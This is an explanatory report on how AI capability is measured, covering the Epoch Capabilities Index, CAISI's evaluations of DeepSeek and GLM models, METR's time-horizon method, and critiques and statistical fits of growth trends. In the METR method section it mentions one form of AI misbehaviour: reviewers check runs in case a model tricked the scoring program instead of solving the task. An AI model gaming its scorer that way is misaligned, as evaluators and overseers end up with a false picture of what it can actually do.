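Developers have a reason to publish their best results, and 14 of the ECI's 59 benchmarks use scores from developers' own reports. Another 32 use scores from external leaderboards, and Epoch AI runs the remaining 13 itself. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick, and relies on the other 45 benchmarks to limit the bias, because their operators publish results whatever the outcome. The 14 developer-reported benchmarks are mostly older tests, such as GSM8K and WinoGrande, so selective reporting mainly distorts the scores of older models. It can also affect newer models indirectly, through the links between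 benchmarks.

The test setup can matter as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on OTIS Mock AIME when it answered directly and 78% when it could reason at length first. Epoch AI used to rate the two settings separately, at 138.1 and 142.5, but now uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across such settings. This suits an estimate of a model's best performance, but a model tested in more settings has more chances of a high score.

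For tasks that take many steps, a model's score also depends on the scaffold (the software that lets it use tools and keep working) and the token budget (the amount of text it may read and write). Two evaluators can therefore get different results for the same model on the same benchmark.

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data, letting the model recall answers instead of working them out. Developers can also tune their models to popular benchmarks without using the actual questions. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind closed ones.

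### How CAISI controls for these problems

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) compared the developer's results with its own. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| CAISI's results | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
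|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private set) | 46% | 63% |

CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not choose those on which DeepSeek did badly. It also kept the agent scaffold and token budgets consistent across models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), each output token counts in full towards a budget, each unique input token counts as 0.23 and each token of total input as 0.02. The limit was 500,000 weighted tokens for each SWE-Bench task and a million for PortBench.

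CAISI runs open-weight models on its own servers with their developers' recommended settings. For GLM-5.2, it first reproduced the results that the developer, Z.ai, had published on two public benchmarks, which makes it less likely that a faulty setup explains low scores elsewhere. Small choices still affected the results, and the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt supplied by Z.ai.

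Two of CAISI's tests, PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, use questions that developers are unlikely to have trained on. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

Such gaps could also have explanations other than contamination. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 test different skills from the public benchmarks, and some of the public benchmarks are close to saturation. For example, V4 and Opus 4.6 both scored above 90% on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, so those tests could hardly have shown a large difference between them.

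CAISI uses a simpler formula than Epoch AI's to combine its results. The formula works with individual questions instead of whole benchmarks and gives every question the same slope. A lead of 400 points on CAISI's scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800, so Opus had about three times the odds. On a task that V4 solved half the time, Opus should succeed about 76% of the time.

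CAISI also weights its five subject areas equally. Ho and colleagues point out that in the ECI, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence. Equal weighting avoids that problem but makes the result depend on how CAISI divides up the subjects. CAISI is part of a government that sees China as a competitor in AI, and outsiders can't rerun PortBench. Fixing the tests in advance reduces the room for bias but doesn't make the choice of tests neutral.

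### What a point on the scale means

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics reply that the assumed curve, rather than the data, determines the size of these steps.

Under the ECI's curve, a rise in score from 88% to 98% reflects almost the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 88%, but under another common S-shaped curve, based on the normal distribution, it reflects only about three-quarters as much. Both curves rank models the same way on a single benchmark. Rankings are therefore more trustworthy than claims that one gain was twice as large as another or that progress has sped up.

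The choice of benchmarks also affects the scale. Designers build new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near zero on them.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that the standard tools were designed for exams taken by many people, whereas AI evaluations usually have few models and many questions, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters. This concern applies particularly to CAISI's approach, which fitted 35 models to thousands of possible model-question results and included 489 problems from SWE-Bench Verified alone. The ECI uses one score per benchmark, so it has far fewer difficulty values to estimate.

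A high ECI also shows only that a model does well on benchmarks. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI.

### More than one kind of capability

A single number is a reasonable summary only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one general dimension dominates the scores. The largest remaining pattern is "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's Claude models.

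The pattern appears in the ECI's prediction errors. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI has responded by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's advantage in software engineering has persisted across most generations. Its weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics ECIs of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general ECIs.

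In September 2026, a research group replaced the single capability C with four, each with its own weight on each benchmark. It also included human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Humans score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles but often close to chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models do the reverse, so no single ranking of difficulty fits both humans and models.

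The four dimensions were abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, the ability to carry out long tasks, and performance on older question-answering tests. The four-dimension model predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did. However, the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the model produced different dimensions.

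They therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The second assumption also means estimates for models with few scores are not independent evidence of progress. For now, the single index is easier to reproduce, while the four-part version is more useful for questions about a particular kind of skill.

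### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to track its own models. Its internal version includes about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The method can estimate a model's capability from any subset of these benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method Anthropic used when evaluating Claude Mythos Preview.

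The internal and public scores are not directly comparable because, as in the three-model example, few results connect the two sets of benchmarks. Most public models have no scores on Anthropic's private tests, so a few models determine how the private tests line up with the public ones. If Anthropic reported an internal score of 160, an outsider could not conclude that the model matched one with a public ECI of 160. Differences between Anthropic's own models are more informative if the company tested them on largely the same benchmarks and calculated their scores in the same fit.

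## Measuring capability by the length of tasks AI completes

A score of 150 on the ECI is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. The nonprofit METR measures capability in a more familiar unit, the time skilled people need to complete a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes.

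A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

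Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they are allowed to use the web, but on most tasks they can't use AI assistants.

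Humans typically attempt each task about four times, and METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If the only two successful attempts take 30 minutes and two hours, the length is one hour. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

METR then runs the model six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs in case the model tricked the scoring program instead of solving the task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

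ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and β measures how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length. The left side is 0 when p is 50% and ln 4, or 1.386, when p is 80%, so the two horizons are:

50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.386)/β)

Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of tasks at four lengths:

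| Human time | 4 min | 16 min | 64 min | 256 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed success | 90% | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Fitted success | 91% | 70% | 37% | 12% |

These results are most likely when α = 3.72 and β = 0.712. The 50% horizon is therefore 2^5.22, or 37 minutes, and the 80% horizon is 2^3.28, or 9.7 minutes.

Because both horizons come from the same two parameters, an improvement on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. If the model's success on the 256-minute tasks rose from 10% to 30% and nothing else changed, a new fit would raise the 50% horizon to 55 minutes but lower the 80% horizon to 8.1 minutes. The flatter curve would predict more failures on short tasks. METR (2026) acknowledges this weakness and says it originally added the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought.

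A model's chance of success can also vary between tasks that are all about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The leading model then had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% ones but grew at a similar rate.

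In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, which revised 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31.

| Model | Version 1.0, minutes (95% interval) | Version 1.1, minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
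| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though METR thinks the new mix of tasks explains some of the change. A quoted time horizon should therefore include its version number. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, while version 1.1 gives 5 hours 20 minutes.

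METR also changed the software that runs the tests. On the old tasks, the new software lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. These differences are well within the intervals, and on the new set of tasks the old and new software gave very similar results.

### When a model outgrows the test

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Claude Opus 4.6 failed too few of the available tasks for a precise estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate is 2.4 times the lower end, but the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate.

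The upper end is so uncertain because, unlike the lower end, it depends on how the curve continues beyond the tasks METR has. If a model solves 60% of eight-hour tasks and β is 0.6, the curve reaches 50% at a horizon of about 13 hours. If the true success rate on eight-hour tasks is 70%, the horizon is 21 hours, and if β is also only 0.3, it is 57 hours. If the true success rate is 50%, the horizon is eight hours whatever β is.

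Choices in the analysis also matter more for long time horizons. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older models less. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

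Longer tasks would solve the problem, but measuring how long people take to complete them is expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Using new, harder tasks, METR found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

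The 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers can be checked. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also included open-ended tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

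This gap is plausible given how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each attempt, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take months to confirm. Kinniment and colleagues, whose report's full title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure", found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a horizon measured on checkable tasks does not show how much.

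The length of the new tasks is also uncertain. Newsroom America describes them as "estimated" to take people far longer than the earlier ones, and an error in those estimates would carry over directly into the 27-hour figure.

### Re-analyses of METR's data

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time, t, makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of version 1.1, with results from 26 models. They replaced the straight line in log₂(t) with a flexible difficulty curve that was the same for all models and could not fall as tasks got longer.

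The fitted difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by predicting results on task types left out of the fit. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, and most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the horizon estimated from the curve fell outside METR's 95% interval.

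The flat stretch mainly affects how to read the progress of older models, because recent ones have horizons well above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in measured horizons. But a similar irregularity could exist among tasks longer than eight hours and would be hard to detect, because METR has timed people on so few of them.

They also found that repeated runs add less information than METR's method assumes. If runs were independent, a model would get the same result on every attempt at a task about 60% of the time, but the actual figure was 83%. Adding tasks would therefore improve the estimates more than repeating the same ones. However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that repeated runs can show how an agent's risk of failure changes as it works through a task, which horizon curves alone cannot.

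METR also treats human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in them:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in human times | Intervals widen by 14% |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Shift all human times by the typical difference between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 either way |
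| Any of the variations tested | Doubling time moves by less than 10% |

Counting people's failed attempts raises the time horizons, because people who failed a task would probably have needed longer than those who succeeded. METR's usual average leaves out failed attempts, so it makes tasks look shorter than they are.

The doubling time hardly changes because an error that affects all tasks by the same factor also affects all models by that factor. If every task really takes twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short. If each recorded doubling of task length were really a factor of 2.2, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become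 3.2.

The 80% horizons may be less reliable. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted a different statistical model to the version 1.1 data and concluded that these horizons were wrong by a factor of about ten.

### Unrealistic tasks and few testers

The time-horizon chart became one of the best-known in AI, and critics questioned whether it supports the conclusions readers drew from it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human testers are a very small, biased sample of the researchers' own peers.

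On the first point, Witkin relies partly on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. METR accepts that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their measured performance drops substantially when judges assess the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

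METR's main defence is that horizons grow quickly in other domains too. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in fields such as science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Self-driving improved more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

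In a comment published on Transformer, Witkin replied that these benchmarks share the same faults. People often guessed the task lengths instead of measuring them, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and developers tune their models to the tests. Agreement between the benchmarks is therefore weaker support than it appears, just as averaging two compute estimates does not remove an error they share.

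Witkin's objection to the testers casts more doubt on the length of a horizon than on its growth. METR says most of its testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they may be faster than typical programmers. But they don't know the project beforehand. METR compares them to new employees or freelance contractors, and thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would take in a familiar job. Either error could change a horizon considerably, but ErnestScribbler's results suggest that the doubling time would barely change if the error were similar for short and long tasks.

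### The 50% threshold

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar for systems whose main weakness is unreliability. He also disputes the claim that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, arguing that METR's tasks would still leave room for improvement at a threshold of 80% or 95%.

METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. In the small example above, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 26 seconds for a model with a 50% horizon of 37 minutes. But the shortest task in the example takes 4 minutes, so the data provide little evidence about whether 26 seconds is right. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are alike, but this is weak evidence because both come from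 the same fitted curve.

Marcus's objection matters most to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. A 50% horizon is more useful where failures are easy to detect, for example when a developer can run a test and discard bad attempts. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* makes the opposite objection, that using a fixed success rate at every task length probably understates progress towards human performance. It argues for a horizon measured relative to people, but concedes that METR needs better human data for this.

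### Comparing benchmarks with work inside AI companies

In late 2026, figures from OpenAI and Google made it possible to compare time horizons with results on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks that its researchers delegated to them, without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
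| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching runs, and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models.

Naam uses these data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's trend from ECI scores give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

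Some of the gap comes from how human time is defined. Naam notes that an expert might finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. If the company figures use expert time and the full factor of ten applies, the gaps shrink to factors of about four and three. Gaps of that size would still matter, and they would fit METR's finding that agents do worse on messy work.

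The evidence for slow growth depends more on the threshold. With the two groups of tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives rough horizons for OpenAI's data:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 51 minutes | about 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. At 80%, it barely grew, because success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% horizons are also much less certain because they are far shorter than the two-hour tasks used in this calculation. Naam's conclusion about growth is therefore stronger for reliable performance than for capability in general.

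Changes in what researchers delegate could bias the growth rate in either direction. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed during the year, so better choices about what to delegate could explain some of the improvement. If researchers instead gave agents harder work as the models improved, the success rates would understate the gain. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, but it cannot show which tasks people would trust an agent to do.

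## Fitting trends and detecting changes of pace

METR's doubling time of 3.6 months comes from fitting a line to a few dozen models' results and converting its slope into months. Most growth rates in this field come from the same kind of fit. They depend on which models the analyst includes, when the series starts and which results developers have not published.

### From a slope to a doubling time

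Training compute grows by multiplication, so analysts plot its logarithm against time and fit a straight line:

log₁₀ C = a + bt

Here C is the training compute, t is the time in years, and the slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year. Two conversions give the figures that people usually quote:

yearly growth = 10^b

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀ 2 / b = 3.61 / b

A doubling time of 3.6 months therefore means a slope of one order of magnitude a year, or tenfold growth.

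| Trend | Slope per year | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 0.40 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Time horizons, 2019 to early 2025 | 0.52 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 0.70 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Time horizons, METR's update of November 2026 | 1.00 | 10× | 3.6 months |

Small differences in yearly growth compound quickly. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training compute is 4× to 6× a year. Over five years, growth of 4× a year multiplies compute by about 1,000, and 6× a year by about 7,800.

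Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be fitted without taking logarithms, because they rise by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI estimates that frontier scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. This growth cannot be expressed as a doubling time, because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

### Which models and which years

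Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* fitted the same kind of line to several selections of models from one database. The data end in May 2024, so the rates are out of date, but they show how much the estimated growth rate depends on which models are included.

| Models included | Period | Yearly growth | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
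| Ten largest at time of release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Ten largest at time of release | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020–2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |
| OpenAI's five main GPT models | to 2024 | 10.9× | 4.0–62.6 |

The rate of 9.5× for language models mostly reflects a low starting point. In 2017 they were far smaller than the largest AI systems of other kinds, and they caught up around mid-2020. After that, the largest language models grew at about the same rate as the rest of the frontier. Anyone extrapolating 9.5× from 2024 would have assumed that language models could keep growing at their catch-up rate after they had caught up.

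Two unusual models can also change a trend. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go, used enormous amounts of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and lowers the rate afterwards from 4.2× to 3.3×.

The exact size of the "top" group matters much less. Epoch AI tried every size from 5 to 20, and the growth rate since 2010 stayed between 5.15× and 5.44×. The rate falls to 3.7× on the same data under Epoch AI's earlier definition, which counted a model as large-scale if its compute was well above the average for its period.

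Some analysts fit trends only to record-setting models, which matches the idea of a frontier but leaves very few data points. When Epoch AI compared language models from China and elsewhere, using only the largest model to date instead of the ten largest lowered the estimated growth rate outside China from 4.8× to 4.2× and raised the Chinese rate from 2.9× to 3.1×.

An analyst can test a trend on data not used to fit it. Using only the models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have found growth of 3.2× a year for all notable models and 6.9× for the ten largest. Projecting those rates from GPT-3 to the release of GPT-4, less than three years later, gives about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, lies between the two, but the higher projection is almost nine times the lower.

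Knowing what drives a trend can help predict when its pace will change. Epoch AI attributed the growth in training compute since 2018 to more chips (1.7× a year), longer training runs (1.5×) and faster chips (1.4×). It estimates that runs have lengthened by 1.4× a year since 2020 and expects them to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year.

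Since 2018, the annual growth rates of the three factors multiply to about 3.6× a year, but training compute grew 4.2× a year. Much of the difference arises because developers disclose different details for different models, so each factor's growth rate comes from a different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year.

### When the largest runs are missing

Gaps do more damage when they depend on the quantity being measured. Statisticians call such data missing not at random. Suppose that the largest training run really grows fourfold every year, but that in the last two years its developer discloses nothing, and the largest visible run is five times smaller:

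| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True largest run | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Largest visible run | 1 | 4 | 16 | 12.8 | 51.2 |

A line fitted to the logarithms of the visible runs has a slope of 0.392, which implies growth of about 2.5× a year instead of 4×. Three years later, the line would underestimate the largest run by a factor of about 21.

The usual error bars don't account for this bias, because they are calculated as if the visible runs were the largest ones. The 90% interval for this fit runs from about 1.7× to 3.6×, which excludes the true rate. The bias comes from the change in disclosure rather than from secrecy itself. If the visible run had been a fifth of the size of the largest run in all five years, every point would have been too low by the same factor and the slope would have been correct.

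An analyst who suspects such a gap can at least bound its effect on the growth estimate. If the hidden runs could be anywhere from one to ten times as large as the visible ones, refitting the line at both extremes gives growth of 2.5× to 4.9×, a wide range that includes the true rate.

The public record of training compute now looks much like the toy example. Compute grew about 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, but a plot of the known records has been flat since, because Grok 4's run, from July 2025, is still the largest with a public estimate. At 5× a year, the largest run would by now be about ten times the size of Grok 4's, and the biggest known data centre could handle a run that large. The flat stretch is therefore much better evidence of secrecy than of a slowdown.

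One remedy is to fill the gaps with estimates. For its comparison of China with other countries, Epoch AI inferred the compute of 11 important models, including GPT-4o, from benchmark scores. Adding these estimates hardly changed the overall result, which suggests that leaving out those models' compute had not distorted it much. This check does not cover models whose existence is unknown outside the companies that built them.

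Databases also have milder gaps. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023 had known training compute. At least 324 models of any kind had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 were prominent enough to count as notable. Small models are the most likely to be left out, so the notability filter distorts counts of models more than estimates of the frontier.

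New models also take months to enter a database, so the latest year appears to have fewer models than it did. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, left out 2024 for this reason. They found that the total compute used to train notable models had grown 6.3× a year from 2017 to 2023, while a separate analysis based on the supply and use of chips projected 3.4× for all AI computing. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one and used 4.1×, a choice they describe as subjective.

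### Costa's audit of the public record

Forecasters often want to know how capability rises with compute, which requires data on both for the same models. In August 2026, Costa checked how many of 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, had public data on both.

| | Closed (27) | Open-weight (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute known | 8 | 35 |
| METR time horizon known | 26 | 0 |
| Both known | 7 | 0 |

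Compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems. Coverage of each measure seems reasonable, with compute available for 43 systems and time horizons for 26, but only seven systems have both. A line fitted to those seven would describe closed models whose compute outsiders could estimate, most of which are not recent.

The evidence also came from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. That is exactly two for each of the 26 systems, which suggests that Costa counted the 50% and 80% horizons separately, although METR derives both from one fitted curve. The Herfindahl index of the sources (the sum of their squared shares) was 0.542, and its inverse gives the equivalent of 1.85 equally large sources. An error in METR's tasks would therefore affect most of the record.

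These percentages describe Costa's selection of systems, not all frontier models, and another selection would give different percentages. Costa chose systems partly for their relevance to a planned analysis of compute and capability, and lists four known systems that the sample omits. The near-total split between open models with known compute and closed models with known horizons is less likely to result from the selection, because it follows from what developers disclose and what METR chooses to test.

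### Joining old and new versions of a test

A long trend usually has to combine several versions of a benchmark. Costa tested whether the versions fit together by taking systems with scores on both and fitting a line:

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score)

The function g converts the scores to a suitable scale, such as a logarithmic one. If β is 1, the new version shifts every score on that scale by the same amount, and growth rates stay the same. Otherwise, it stretches or compresses the scale, so a change of version can look like a change of pace.

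For seven systems with horizons on both METR's version 1.0 and version 1.1, β was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Dividing version 1.0's doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, so the stretched scale alone could account for most of the fall to 131 days in version 1.1. An analyst who joined old results for early models to new results for later ones could mistake this change in scale for faster progress.

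Costa's second test used six systems to compare MMLU, a set of exam questions, with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The value of β depended on the choice of g. On the logit scale, ln(s / (1 − s)), β was 0.976, so the versions seemed to differ by a simple shift. With raw percentages it was 1.312, and with logarithms 1.984. The logit suits scores that can't go below 0% or above 100%, but that doesn't prove the two tests measure the same thing. MMLU-Pro has different questions that need more reasoning.

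Both tests have low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. With so few systems in common, they had an 80% chance of detecting a β about 25% away from 1, and a lower chance if β was closer to 1. For a true difference as small as the one observed between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the power was 6%, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms, so failing to find a difference there is almost no evidence that none exists. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 systems for the MMLU pair and 31 for METR's versions, if their scores had the same spread and noise as those in the audit. Choosing systems from the whole range of scores would reduce the number needed.

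### Testing for a break

To test whether a trend has changed pace, analysts compare a single straight line with one that bends at some date. The bent line always fits at least as well, because it has more parameters to adjust, so they need a penalty for complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + p ln n

Here n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and p is the number of parameters. Analysts choose the version with the lower BIC. They can then draw many random samples from the data, with replacement, and count how often the break still appears.

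The data can strongly support a break but leave its date uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled its data on the ten largest models 1,000 times, a fit with a slowdown was preferred every time, but the estimated date ranged from late 2016 to mid-2019. The result can also depend on minor settings, such as the minimum number of models required on each side of a break. In the comparison with China, Epoch AI set this minimum at ten and found no break outside China. With a minimum of five, the preferred fit had a break in late 2019 and growth of 4.4× a year afterwards, instead of a steady 4.8×. Any such minimum also delays detection of a recent break until enough new models have come out.

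Ho and colleagues, who devised the method behind the ECI, tested how quickly it could detect an acceleration. They simulated models whose capabilities suddenly began to improve two, four or eight times as fast, generated benchmark scores for them, and fitted a bent line to the resulting estimates. With moderate noise, they detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if the acceleration affected all the models. Larger accelerations were hardly any quicker to detect. Noise had a much greater effect on detection time, which rose about fourfold when noise increased from half the baseline level to four times that level.

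The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If a real acceleration had a 10% chance of occurring in a given period, and the method never missed one, then out of 1,000 periods it would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag 342. An alarm would be right only 23% of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. Detection is probably slower in practice than in the simulations, because outsiders get data on a model only after its developer releases it and someone tests it.

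### The acceleration of 2024

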